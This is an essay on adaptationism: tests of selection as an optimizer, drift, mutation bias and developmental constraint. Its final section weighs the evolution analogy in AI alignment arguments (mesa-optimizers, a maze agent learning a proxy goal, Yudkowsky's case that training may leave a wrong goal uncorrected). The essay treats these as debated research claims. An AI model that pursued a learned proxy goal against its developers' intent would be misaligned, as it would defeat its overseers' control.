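Richard Dawkins seems to hold the explanatory view without the empirical one. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. If so, empirical adaptationism is false of molecules, but this doesn't trouble Dawkins, because nobody thinks neutral changes built the eye. Dawkins wrote that theories of non-adaptive change may matter, but "only in the boring parts of evolution". Godfrey-Smith adds that Dawkins and Dennett sometimes slip into the stronger claim that selection shaped nearly everything. According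 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, Mayr accepted the explanatory and methodological views but rejected the empirical one. George Williams relied heavily on selection in his explanations but rejected the methodological view, calling adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they have to.

If empirical adaptationism is correct, many sentences of the form "selection optimized for X" are true, at least in the weak sense of "optimized". Methodological adaptationism bears on whether such sentences are useful, so it supports the as-if reading. A biologist can start by asking what a designer would do, even if selection often falls short of that, because the shortfall may show where to look for other causes.

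Explanatory adaptationism is hard to test, and it doesn't favor any of the three readings, since someone who finds the eye more puzzling than the toenail can still restate "designed" in causal terms. Kimura thought a true theory was valuable whether or not it concerned adaptation, and toenails evolved just as eyes did. Dawkins and Dennett reply that apparent design was once the best reason to believe in a creator, so explaining it matters for a secular view of the world. Godfrey-Smith agrees, but he points out that the importance of explaining design doesn't give selection any more power over what evolves.

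### Orzack and Sober's test

Experiments and measurements can bear directly on empirical adaptationism. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, start by distinguishing three propositions about a trait in a population:

- **U:** Selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- **I:** Selection was an important cause of the trait's evolution.
- **O:** Selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait's evolution, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it is fitter than the alternatives open to that kind of organism. (Elephants don't fail this test because they cannot fly away from predators.)

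O implies I, and I implies U, but not the other way round. Suppose a gene variant lowers fitness by 0.001 percent in a breeding population of 1,000. Geneticists treat a variant as effectively neutral if twice the population size times the disadvantage is far below 1, and here it is 0.02. Selection acts on the variant, but a biologist can ignore selection when predicting what will happen to it, so U is true and I is false. In the sickle-cell case, I is true and O is false, because selection matters a great deal but the best genotype does not breed true.

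To test O, a biologist builds a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. If the model's predictions fit the measurements, and adding the other factors would not significantly improve the fit, selection is a sufficient explanation. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level. They suggest that 40 or 50 suitable studies might be enough to assess it, and they would accept adaptationism if 45 of 50 traits passed.

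A test has to measure numerically how well the data fit the prediction. Many biologists check only whether a trait differs from some baseline in the predicted direction, then judge by eye how close it comes to the prediction. Orzack and Sober quote three verdicts on the sex-ratio data that Werren published in 1980. One book says the data meet the predictions "with incredible precision", another says they match closely, and a third finds "a great deal of scatter".

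Individuals must fit the model too. A female digger wasp either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and she makes about a dozen of these choices in her life. A model that predicted digging in 60 percent of cases would match the population's average if every female dug 60 percent of the time, but also if 60 percent always dug and the rest never did. In the second population, selection may explain the average, but it doesn't explain why one female digs and another does not. Orzack and Sober therefore accept O only for the first. Jane Brockmann, Dawkins and colleagues studied real digger wasps in 1979. In New Hampshire, the overall mix of choices fitted their model and the females did not differ significantly from one another, so the trait passes Orzack and Sober's test. The model failed for a population in Michigan.

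Godfrey-Smith would not count a stable mix of different types against empirical adaptationism, because selection can produce such a mix. This is a fair point about the power of selection, but a claim that individuals behave optimally still needs evidence about individuals.

### Sex ratios in a parasitic wasp

Orzack and colleagues ran the other set of studies that meets these requirements, on the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Fisher's argument for equal investment does not apply to these wasps, because they mate where they hatch, often with their siblings. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that selection in such cases favors mothers who produce more daughters than sons. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* explains that this bias toward daughters limits competition between brothers and gives them more females to mate with.

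The best sex ratio depends on how many females lay eggs together. Suppose two females each lay 20 eggs on the same host, and their young mate there before the daughters leave. If each lays 5 sons and 15 daughters, a mother has grandchildren through her 15 daughters. Her sons are half the males, so they also mate with half of the 30 young females, which gives her another 15 families of grandchildren and a total of 30. A mother who switched to 10 sons and 10 daughters would have 10 families through her daughters. Her sons would be two-thirds of the males and mate with two-thirds of the 25 young females, for a total of about 26.7. If she switched to 2 sons and 18 daughters, her total would be about 27.4. Neither change pays, so 25 percent sons is the optimum for two females. By the same reasoning, it is 37.5 percent for four, and it approaches half for large groups. (Inbreeding makes the exact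 figures for wasps slightly lower.)

A female laying alone should produce almost no sons, because they would compete only with one another. Strictly, the model predicts none, but in many species lone females almost always produce some. A standard statistical test divides by the expected number of males, so when that number is zero, a single son makes the mismatch infinite.

Orzack and colleagues bred 12 strains from one natural population, each descended from a single female, and measured several females from each strain. They recorded the sex ratios that females produced when alone, when another wasp had already used the host, and when laying alongside various numbers of other females. They compared the last of these with the model's predictions using a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the share of sons rises every time the predicted share does. They counted a strain as fitting the model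 if the margin of error around its correlation reached 0.95, and none of the 12 strains met this standard. For all three behaviors, most strains followed the predicted trend, but they differed significantly in how well they fitted. Orzack and Sober conclude that I is true of these traits and that the data do not support O. They suspect that the wasps' genetics kept selection from reaching the optimum, but call this unproven.

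The correlation does not detect a constant error, since a strain that always laid ten percentage points too many sons would still score 1. Chance variation between broods can also lower the correlation, even in a strain that follows the best rule. Differences between strains are therefore better evidence, because strains from one population cannot all be following the best rule if they respond differently to the same situation.

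Research on fig wasps suggests how selection could produce the right trend in sex ratios but not the exact numbers. *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* reports that females lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters, which experimenters found by killing females partway through laying. A female who lays fewer eggs, perhaps because rivals have taken the space, therefore produces a larger share of sons. Her sex ratio changes in roughly the right direction even if she cannot count her rivals.

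### Objections to the test

The philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher argued in 1996 that Orzack and Sober's test favors adaptationism. If a selection-only model fits the data, the test treats selection as the explanation, even if a drift-only model would fit equally well. Orzack and Sober say that biologists need more evidence in such cases, but Godfrey-Smith notes that their main statement of the test leaves this out.

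Brandon and Rausher also objected to using optimality models at all, because local optimality is a separate claim from the importance of selection. For example, selection could be the only force driving the cycle in the lizards whose three kinds of male replace one another, yet no kind of male is best. The trait would therefore fail the test for O. Orzack and Sober accept that selection can act alone where no optimum exists, but their definition of adaptationism requires both that selection is important and that the trait is locally optimal.

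Another worry is that the test could be unfair to selection. A fuller model has more adjustable numbers, so it will usually fit existing data better. Part of the improvement may come from matching accidents of the sample, which statisticians call overfitting and which can make the model worse at predicting new data. Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing models of equal complexity. One might describe selection in great detail, while another describes it more roughly and adds some information about drift. This would deal with overfitting. It would also answer the charge of bias, because the model with drift would be compared on equal terms.

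Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, doubts that biologists can test empirical adaptationism at all. This is the claim that selection is usually the most important cause of evolution, and testing it requires comparing selection's contribution with those of other causes. That is easy when two people push a cart in the same direction, one three times as hard as the other. But suppose one gene produces both a trait that raises fitness by 5 percent and another that lowers it by 2 percent. The harmful trait spreads because selection favors the gene and because the gene links the two traits, so we can't say what percentage of the result each cause contributed. The same problem arises in Wright's shifting balance theory, where drift takes a population across a fitness valley and selection takes it up the next peak.

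Orzack and Sober avoid this problem by asking whether selection is the *only* important cause, which they can test without working out how much each cause contributed. But the answer can depend on how far back the explanation starts. Suppose that a mottled moth, better hidden than the dark one, once appeared and died out by chance. Selection is enough to explain why dark moths replaced light ones after that loss, but an explanation that starts earlier must include drift. Brandon and Rausher suggest starting when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang replies that the studies would then cover very different periods. The period would start in 2003 for citrate use in Lenski's bacteria, but would last about 200 million years for the deep-sea vision of the coelacanth, a fish. Zhang sees no reason to give both results equal weight. This objection is not decisive, because a claim about most traits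 can count each trait once, whatever its age.

Sampling is a harder problem. To conclude anything about most traits, biologists need a representative sample, but they have no list of traits to draw it from. They may disagree about whether a chin is a trait at all, or whether the eyes of different species count as one trait or many. If they used only traits they had already studied, the result would partly reflect which traits they find interesting. Zhang notes that nobody had carried out the 50-trait test in the 28 years since Orzack and Sober proposed it.

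Biologists can still test whether selection optimized a particular trait, and they can use optimality models without believing in adaptationism. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik distinguishes a strong use of these models from a weak one. The strong use implies that selection was the only important influence on the outcome, and Potochnik thinks biologists seldom intend it. In the weak use, a model is meant only to represent selection's role accurately. The weak use is a form of the as-if reading, and the *Nasonia* models meet its standard for most strains.

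### Does every kind rest on the explanatory kind?

The philosopher Tim Lewens later expanded the list to seven. He divided empirical adaptationism into pan-selectionism (selection is the most significant force acting on populations), good designism (evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms) and gradualism (adaptations always come from selection on small variations). Pan-selectionism can be right about an animal that is not well designed. For example, an animal that runs on its hind legs might do best with long hind legs and short forelegs. If its development lengthens all four legs together, selection may favor four long legs as the best available option.

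Lewens also distinguished two strengths of methodological adaptationism. On the weaker version, biologists must start by assuming that traits are adaptations in order to recognize the ones that are. On the stronger version, they need this assumption to recognize non-adaptations too. The last two kinds on the list are explanatory adaptationism and "epistemological optimism", the belief that biologists can find good evidence about the functions and origins of traits.

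Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that all of these depend on the explanatory kind. The argument relies on an ambiguity in asking why a trait evolved. Selection can explain why dark moths evolved rather than the other available variants, since birds ate more of the light ones. But it may not explain why dark moths evolved rather than moths with the exact pattern of the bark. If no such moth ever hatched, the birds' choices cannot explain its absence. Orzack and Sober's model cannot explain it either, because it compares only the variants that were available.

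A biologist may claim only that selection explains why one available variant prevailed over the others. Novick doesn't count this as adaptationism, because structuralists, who explain the forms of organisms by how development generates them, can accept it. A biologist may instead claim, without qualification, that selection explains the trait. Novick considers this explanatory adaptationism, because it treats questions about unavailable variants as secondary. A good example is Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin, in which he wrote that their five alternatives were all "ultimately based on natural selection" and therefore legitimate parts of the adaptationist program.

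Novick is right that these are different questions, but the conclusion depends on a strict rule that no claim counts as adaptationism if supporters of a major rival view can accept it. Even the modest claim excludes some views, such as the view that drift often spreads the worse of two available variants. Godfrey-Smith's definition also includes the claim that few constraints limit variation. Structuralists would dispute this, and biologists can investigate it by seeing which variants mutation produces, without deciding which question matters most. Novick's argument is therefore stronger against Orzack and Sober's version than against Godfrey-Smith's.

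Novick argues that because methods serve goals, looking for adaptations first is good general advice only if finding adaptations is the main goal. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd prefers to begin with the neutral question of which evolutionary factors account for a trait's form and distribution. But a biologist who cares mainly about constraints also has a reason to look for adaptations first, if departures from an optimum are a good way to discover constraints.

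## Drift, mutation bias and developmental constraint

To answer Lloyd's question about which factors account for a trait, biologists need to know what can happen without selection for that trait. A variant can spread by chance or because it arose before a better one. An organism's development may also produce some forms often and others never.

### How often chance decides

A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies. Eventually, every copy in the population will descend from one of these. A new mutation that makes no difference to fitness has the same chance as any other copy of being that ancestor, 1/(2N), which is one in 2,000 for a population of 1,000. By Haldane's rule, a beneficial mutation's chance is 2*s*, where *s* is its fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore has one chance in 50, which makes it 40 times as likely to take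 over this population as a neutral one. If neutral mutations arise more than 40 times as often as mutations this good, most of the variants that take over in this population will be neutral.

The rate at which neutral changes accumulate does not depend on population size, as Stoltzfus (2018) explains in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*. In a diploid population of size N, if each gene copy mutates with probability u per generation, 2Nu new mutations arise, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading through the whole population. The product is u, because a larger population produces more mutations but each is proportionally less likely to spread.

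According to Kimura's neutral theory, most differences in DNA and proteins come from mutation and drift, while selection removes harmful mutations. Biologists can look for signs of this selection in genes. Because the genetic code is redundant, some changes in a gene leave its protein the same. If changes that alter the protein accumulate more slowly than those that don't, selection has probably been removing many of them.

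Biologists still disagree about how much molecular evolution is strictly neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kimura and Michael Lynch with John Gillespie, who thought selection nearly always plays some role. Some molecules may even be close to optimal. In 1976 two biochemists argued that triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, is catalytically "perfect". Such enzymes are compatible with the neutral theory, which is about most molecular changes, not all of them.

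### Why mutation rates stop falling

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so one would expect selection to keep improving DNA copying and repair until mutations almost ceased. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant, who first asked why this has not happened, suggested that organisms may be unable to prevent every mutation. Lynch proposed a different answer, the drift barrier.

Suppose a gene variant makes DNA repair slightly worse, so that one in 100 of its carriers' offspring has an extra mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1 percent. In a sexual species, the variant soon separates from most of the mutations it causes. Its disadvantage is therefore roughly the fitness lost to one generation's extra mutations, as *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains. Here that is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.001 percent. In a breeding population of 1,000, a disadvantage this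 small is effectively neutral, as the last section showed, so the variant can spread by drift. In a population of ten million, selection will almost certainly remove it. Repair should therefore stop improving sooner in small populations.

The broad pattern fits. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) reports that mutation rates per DNA letter per generation are 100 to 1,000 times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled eukaryotes, which have far larger populations. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found a similar inverse relationship between population size and the rate of DNA insertions and deletions in 14 species. An experiment also counts somewhat against Sturtevant's suggestion. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), microbes that had lost one repair system quickly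 evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so their remaining systems had room for improvement. But these populations started with unusually high rates, which made improvements more valuable.

It is less clear that the drift barrier explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose population sizes vary much less. Accurate copying also takes energy, and *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (2024) adds another factor, how long animals reproduce.

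If the drift barrier is real, a vertebrate's mutation rate can be higher than the best rate without any compensating benefit, because the remaining improvements in copying accuracy are too small for selection to preserve. A biologist who reasoned like a designer might explain the high rate as a trade-off, in which less accurate copying saves energy for something else, and that may be part of the answer.

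### When the more common mutation wins

Drift affects which beneficial variants survive, but mutation first determines which ones exist. Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus studied the consequences in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (2001). Imagine light moths on sooty trees, with two possible mutations that would help them. One makes a moth dark and raises its fitness by 1 percent. The other makes it mottled and raises its fitness by 2 percent. If mutations are rare, the first one to escape early loss usually takes over before the other appears, and the odds are:

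odds of dark over mottled = (mutation rate to dark / mutation rate to mottled) × (advantage of dark / advantage of mottled)

If the dark mutation has half the advantage of the other color but arises 16 times as often, the odds are 16 × 1/2, or 8 to 1, in its favor. Doubling the rate at which a variant arises has the same effect on the odds as doubling its advantage. Stronger selection doesn't change the odds if both advantages grow in proportion. In simulations with a population of 1,000, Stoltzfus varied the strength of selection 200-fold, and the odds stayed the same.

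The moths could still become mottled later if the mutation can also occur in dark moths and improves their fitness. On a rugged fitness landscape, it may not improve their fitness, and the population then stays on the lower peak.

Fisher and Haldane had argued that mutation could not steer evolution in this way, because mutation rates are too low compared with typical selective advantages for mutation alone to make a variant common when selection opposes it. Stoltzfus replies that this holds only when all the relevant variants are already present, and compares two kinds of restaurant. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. At a sushi conveyor where salmon passes five times as often as tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the two seldom pass together. The simulations showed the same contrast. When both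 variants started at just 0.5 percent of the population, the fitter one nearly always won, and mutation bias had essentially no effect.

Experiments confirm that mutation bias can affect adaptation. In *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Alejandro Couce and others exposed three strains of *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. The strains tended to produce different kinds of mutation, and the resistance mutations that spread in each one differed accordingly. In a 2017 study of three kinds of virus that infect bacteria, the most frequent adaptive change was never the fittest. In leukemia, either of two changes at the same site in a protein can make cancer cells resistant to the drug imatinib. The change more common in patients gives less resistance, but mutation produces it more often.

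Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, measured the effect of mutation bias on adaptive protein changes. They used 713 cases of probable adaptation from yeast experiments, 602 from *E. coli* experiments and 4,413 from drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria taken from patients. They estimated a coefficient, β, for how closely the number of adaptive changes of each type followed that type's mutation rate. If one type of mutation is four times as common as another, a β of 1 means four times as many adaptive changes, a β of 0.5 means twice as many, and a β of 0 means no difference. The estimates were 1.05 for yeast, 0.98 for *E. coli* and 0.85 for tuberculosis, though the tuberculosis estimate is imprecise.

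Some of the yeast and *E. coli* changes were probably harmless passengers that spread along with a useful mutation, and passengers would reflect mutation rates. Cano and colleagues estimated that passengers made up about 24 percent of the yeast cases and 13 percent of the *E. coli* cases. The effect remained strong when they removed the 40 percent of cases that contributed most to it.

Mutation rates can predict adaptation poorly even when β is close to 1. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.68 for yeast, 0.41 for *E. coli* and only 0.16 for tuberculosis. Few mutations protect the tuberculosis bacterium from any given drug, and a single change that gives resistance to isoniazid accounts for 445 of the 4,413 cases. Selection by the drug determines which few changes are useful, and mutation rates then affect how often each of them occurs. The biologist Erik Svensson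 may therefore have been partly right when he wrote in 2022 that no convincing evidence showed mutation rates "alone" to have a strong influence on adaptation. But Cano and colleagues claim that mutation and selection act together, and their data support this.

A long-standing bias in mutation can also use up the beneficial mutations of the types it makes common. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes *E. coli* strains that Deepa Agashe and colleagues engineered to mutate in unusual ways. Strains that produced more of the normally rare types of mutation had access to more beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had access to up to ten times fewer. A likely reason is that most of the common mutations had already occurred in past populations, and selection had kept the beneficial ones.

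### Are mutations rarer in important genes?

Selection might also influence where mutations occur. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported that in thale cress, a small weed, mutations are about half as frequent within genes as between them, and rarer still in essential genes. If so, past selection has made the supply of variation less harmful.

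Critics questioned the data because errors in reading DNA are far more common than real mutations. A sequencing machine may, for example, read AAAGAAA as AAAAAAA. In *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the 4,322 mutations that Monroe and colleagues had reported in the plants' body cells, and could confirm only 160, or 3.7 percent. In the more reliable data, they found no sign that essential genes mutate less. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) objected to a second line of evidence, from variation in natural populations, because selection that removes harmful mutations after they occur could produce the same pattern.

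Monroe and colleagues acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2023) that their software had counted the same DNA readings twice in one dataset. But in their reply to Wang and colleagues, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) examined more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several studies and again found fewer in genes and in essential genes. Inherited mutations are easier to identify reliably. Sequencing errors also would not explain why the difference between genes and other DNA disappeared in plants without a particular repair protein.

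Later results support the finding that genes mutate less than other DNA more strongly than they support the proposed mechanism. *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem* (2025) reports two to four times as many mutations between genes as within them in two potato varieties. Monroe and colleagues think a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA attracts repair to genes. In *Mutational consequences of perturbing DNA repair and chromatin state in Arabidopsis*, Meyer and Schmitz (2026) found that only one repair pathway acted preferentially on genes. That pathway works on genes the cell is using, and it is not the one Monroe and colleagues had emphasized. Of six mutants with altered packaging proteins, only one had a different mutation rate.

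The drift barrier also limits what selection could have achieved here. Protecting a single gene from mutation brings too small a benefit for selection to preserve, so Monroe and colleagues propose that selection favored a link between repair and a mark that many important genes share. If they are right, harmful mutations are somewhat less frequent, but a plant's need for a useful mutation still does not cause it to arise.

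### Which forms development can produce

Development can turn random mutations into a far from random set of bodies. John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint in 1985 as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on their variability, that results from how development works. Some biologists dislike the word "bias". *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) reports Isaac Salazar-Ciudad's objection that nobody should expect development to produce every form a biologist can imagine. But the definition doesn't depend on that expectation, because biologists can count how often each form appears when selection is absent or weak.

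In the 1980s Pere Alberch and Emily Gale treated the growing limbs of frogs and salamanders with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, so the feet developed from fewer cells and often lacked toes. Frogs tended to lose the innermost toe and salamanders the outer ones. In each group, these are among the last toes to form. Species that have evolved fewer toes usually lack the same ones. A biologist therefore need not find a separate advantage in losing those particular toes, although selection may explain why the number of toes fell.

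In the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, two eyespots on the forewing tend to be large or small together because they develop in the same way. Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported in 2002 that they had bred butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one, in both combinations. Development had made these combinations uncommon, but selection could still produce them without much difficulty. In a later experiment, selection failed to change the colors of the two eyespots independently. So development can link the same two eyespots more tightly in one trait than in another, and breeding experiments can test this directly.

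Such experiments cover few generations, so biologists have also compared the variation that development produces with evolution over millions of years. In 2017 David Houle and colleagues found that the ways mutations change a fruit fly's wings closely match the ways wings differ among its relatives after 40 million years of evolution. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years. As a second measure of what development tends to produce, they used differences between a fly's left and right wings. Both wings share the same genes and surroundings, so these differences come from accidents of development. The shape changes that mutations and these accidents most often produce are also those in which fly families differ most, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.87 respectively.

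This is weaker evidence that development steers evolution than it looks, because the wings have changed far too slowly for a shortage of variation to be the whole explanation. Rohner and Berger calculated that mutation and drift alone would have made the families diverge about 10,000 times as much as they did, so something must have kept removing most of the variation. Mutations affecting wing shape may also do harm elsewhere in the body. Rohner and Berger looked for this in 71 lines of another fly and found no link between wing shape and survival, growth or fertility, though they could have missed a weak one. They think it more plausible that selection has favored certain combinations of wing traits for so long that it has shaped both the differences between species and development itself.

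Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a simpler explanation. Many mutations change both the size and the shape of a wing, so selection on size alone also removes many shape variants, and the shapes that do evolve reflect the variation that mutation supplies. Simulations using real data on fruit-fly mutations reproduced the match between mutation and divergence. Of the 25 wing traits measured in real flies, size has the least genetic variation relative to what mutation adds, as expected if selection acts on it most strongly. But in the simulations, strong selection on size slowed the evolution of shape only about a hundredfold, so the model may not explain all of the slowness that Rohner and Berger found.

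If Cai is right, many differences in wing shape between families gave no advantage, even though selection acted on the wing throughout. If Rohner and Berger are right, the constraint is partly a product of earlier selection. Under either explanation, the close match between mutation and evolution does not by itself show that development prevented selection from producing other wing shapes.

### Optimizing with a limited supply

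Despite drift, mutation bias and developmental constraint, selection can still be an optimizer in the weak sense that the literal reading can support. Stochastic gradient descent also takes noisy steps, and engineers who can adjust only some of a network's parameters can still reduce its loss. But "the moths are dark because selection optimized them for concealment" adds to "selection optimized the moths for concealment" the claim that this optimization explains their color. Novick's argument about unavailable variants implies that if the mottled mutation had not yet occurred, selection cannot explain why the moths are not mottled. Mutation rates can help explain it. For a neutral change in DNA, even the claim that selection optimized it is false.

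The supply of mutations limits the as-if reading, and biologists can check it in advance. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, β fell from about 1 toward 0 as the supply of mutations grew, because good variants increasingly competed with one another. A biologist who asks which available option is best should therefore do better with a large, varied population than with a small one that depends on rare mutations, where the biologist also needs to know how often each option arises. The causal restatement that the metaphorical reading requires must also include how often each option arises. For example, the common type of resistant leukemia cell is common both because it survives the drug and because the mutation that produces it happens often.

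The stronger claim fails more often for some kinds of trait than for others. Many biologists who think selection explains most visible traits, such as leg length, accept that it explains much less about DNA and protein sequences. Nobody has a comparable count for visible traits, and the answer may depend on how wide a range of forms biologists compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith that populations may often be near a fitness peak when biologists compare similar forms, such as slightly longer and shorter legs. Across the whole range of imaginable animals, however, most forms have never existed, often because of constraints.

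## Evolution's goals in arguments about AI training

Developers choose what to train an AI system for but don't directly choose what the trained system will pursue. Some researchers who worry about this gap treat human evolution as a precedent. They argue that evolution optimized humans for spreading their genes, yet humans now use contraception. The argument starts from a claim of the form "selection optimized for X", so its strength may depend on how we read that claim.

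### The argument from inclusive genetic fitness

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its usual vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it does not search for ways to do so. Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, so they call it a "base optimizer". If the resulting network also works by searching, for instance by comparing plans and choosing the best, they call it a "mesa-optimizer".

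A training process and the agent it produces may search for different things. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in many mazes, and every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will score equally well until they face a maze with a blue door and red objects.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as a biological example of a base optimizer. Its objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Plants follow built-in rules, but human brains search and plan. People plan for food, company and mates, and seldom care how common their gene variants are, so some decide not to have children.

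As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Evolution optimized human beings for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Human beings do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, as their use of contraception shows.
3. So a system optimized for X may not pursue X.

Hubinger and colleagues need the example of evolution to show only what may happen in AI training. They call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they use other arguments to make their case about AI.

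Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published a later edition as *AGI Ruin*. He writes that our ancestors were optimized for relative fitness, "this one thing and nothing else". In his account, human desires still served that end after the invention of farming, but stopped serving it when people developed contraception and much other technology in one fast burst. He expects something similar in AI because training corrects false beliefs, which produce bad predictions, but does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce good behavior on the training examples.

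In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares called it "an analogy" on the podcast Clearer Thinking. One objection is that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people want things that used to go along with spreading genes. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, although donating is an easy way to have more descendants. They then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about DNA.

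*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that this example relies on the wrong idea of a gene. Selection spreads heritable traits, whatever material carries them. An animal could easily pack extra copies of its DNA into every cell, but this would not make it fitter. So if the new machinery carried the parents' traits to later generations, parents who chose it would still pass on what selection favors. The objection works against the imagined treatment, but not against the sperm bank example, where people give up ordinary descendants.

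### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise with a moth-breeding example. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, whose color depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed, along with three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the 120 light copies become 5,400, or 45 for each original copy. The 80 dark copies become 2,600, or 32.5 each.

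These two numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for paleness. Fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favored paleness. The arithmetic stays the same if birds choose instead, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimizes for particular traits in particular settings. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this, arguing that on each of four major definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

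Selection can even reverse which trait it favors. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Once they have killed their rivals, the toxin is a waste of energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, the antidote is wasteful too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These bacteria have no defense against the toxin, so making it becomes useful again. Yudkowsky's own 2008 definition of optimization excludes such cycles.

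Sotala also disputes the second premise. On his view, selection gave people many desires, including desires for sex and for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Children are a burden to foragers but an asset to farmers, and foragers tend to have smaller families. Parents could also limit their families long before modern contraception, by infanticide or neglect. People who have few children today may therefore be weighing their desires much as their ancestors did. But modern contraception did change something important, because it lets women avoid the strain and dangers of pregnancy, which infanticide does not.

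Defenders of the first premise reply that the traits selection favored were not arbitrary. A breeder can make pale moths reproduce more simply by choosing them, whereas in the wild a color spreads only if it already helps moths survive and reproduce. When the bark changes, the favored color changes too, but each color aided reproduction at the time it was favored.

This reply is right about what the favored traits share, and it explains why a biologist can predict the reversal. But fitness isn't another trait that selection favored alongside concealment, because a moth's fitness results from its traits and surroundings. Both sides can therefore accept that selection favored many traits, each because it aided reproduction where and when it occurred. They disagree about whether to call this optimizing for one thing.

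Sotala thinks the disagreement matters for AI because developers can keep the training criterion fixed, whereas the traits that selection favors keep changing. He therefore expects AI systems to stick to what developers train them for more reliably than humans have stuck to fitness. A fixed criterion removes one source of mismatch, but the criterion in the maze example is also fixed, and the agent may still learn to look for red things.

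### Are humans a success or a failure?

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite lesson. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by something like the number of copies of human genes. By that standard, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. Evolution would have failed if people had become too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. If this were common, Cannell argues, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, but we have found none. On this view, what individual people want is irrelevant because the species has prospered.

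One critic answered that selection favors genes that increase their *share* of the gene pool, even if the total number of copies falls. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less, and gene B does the reverse. A spreads and B disappears, even if A drives the species to extinction. Defectors spread in the prisoner's dilemma in much the same way, while mean fitness falls. Cannell replied that by this standard, a gene that reached a 100 percent share while shrinking its species from a million members to ten would be a complete success.

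Cannell's reply shows that a gene's share is a strange measure of success for a species, but the critic is right that share better describes which genes spread. Nothing in the process of selection makes either measure the correct one. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises the related difficulty that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

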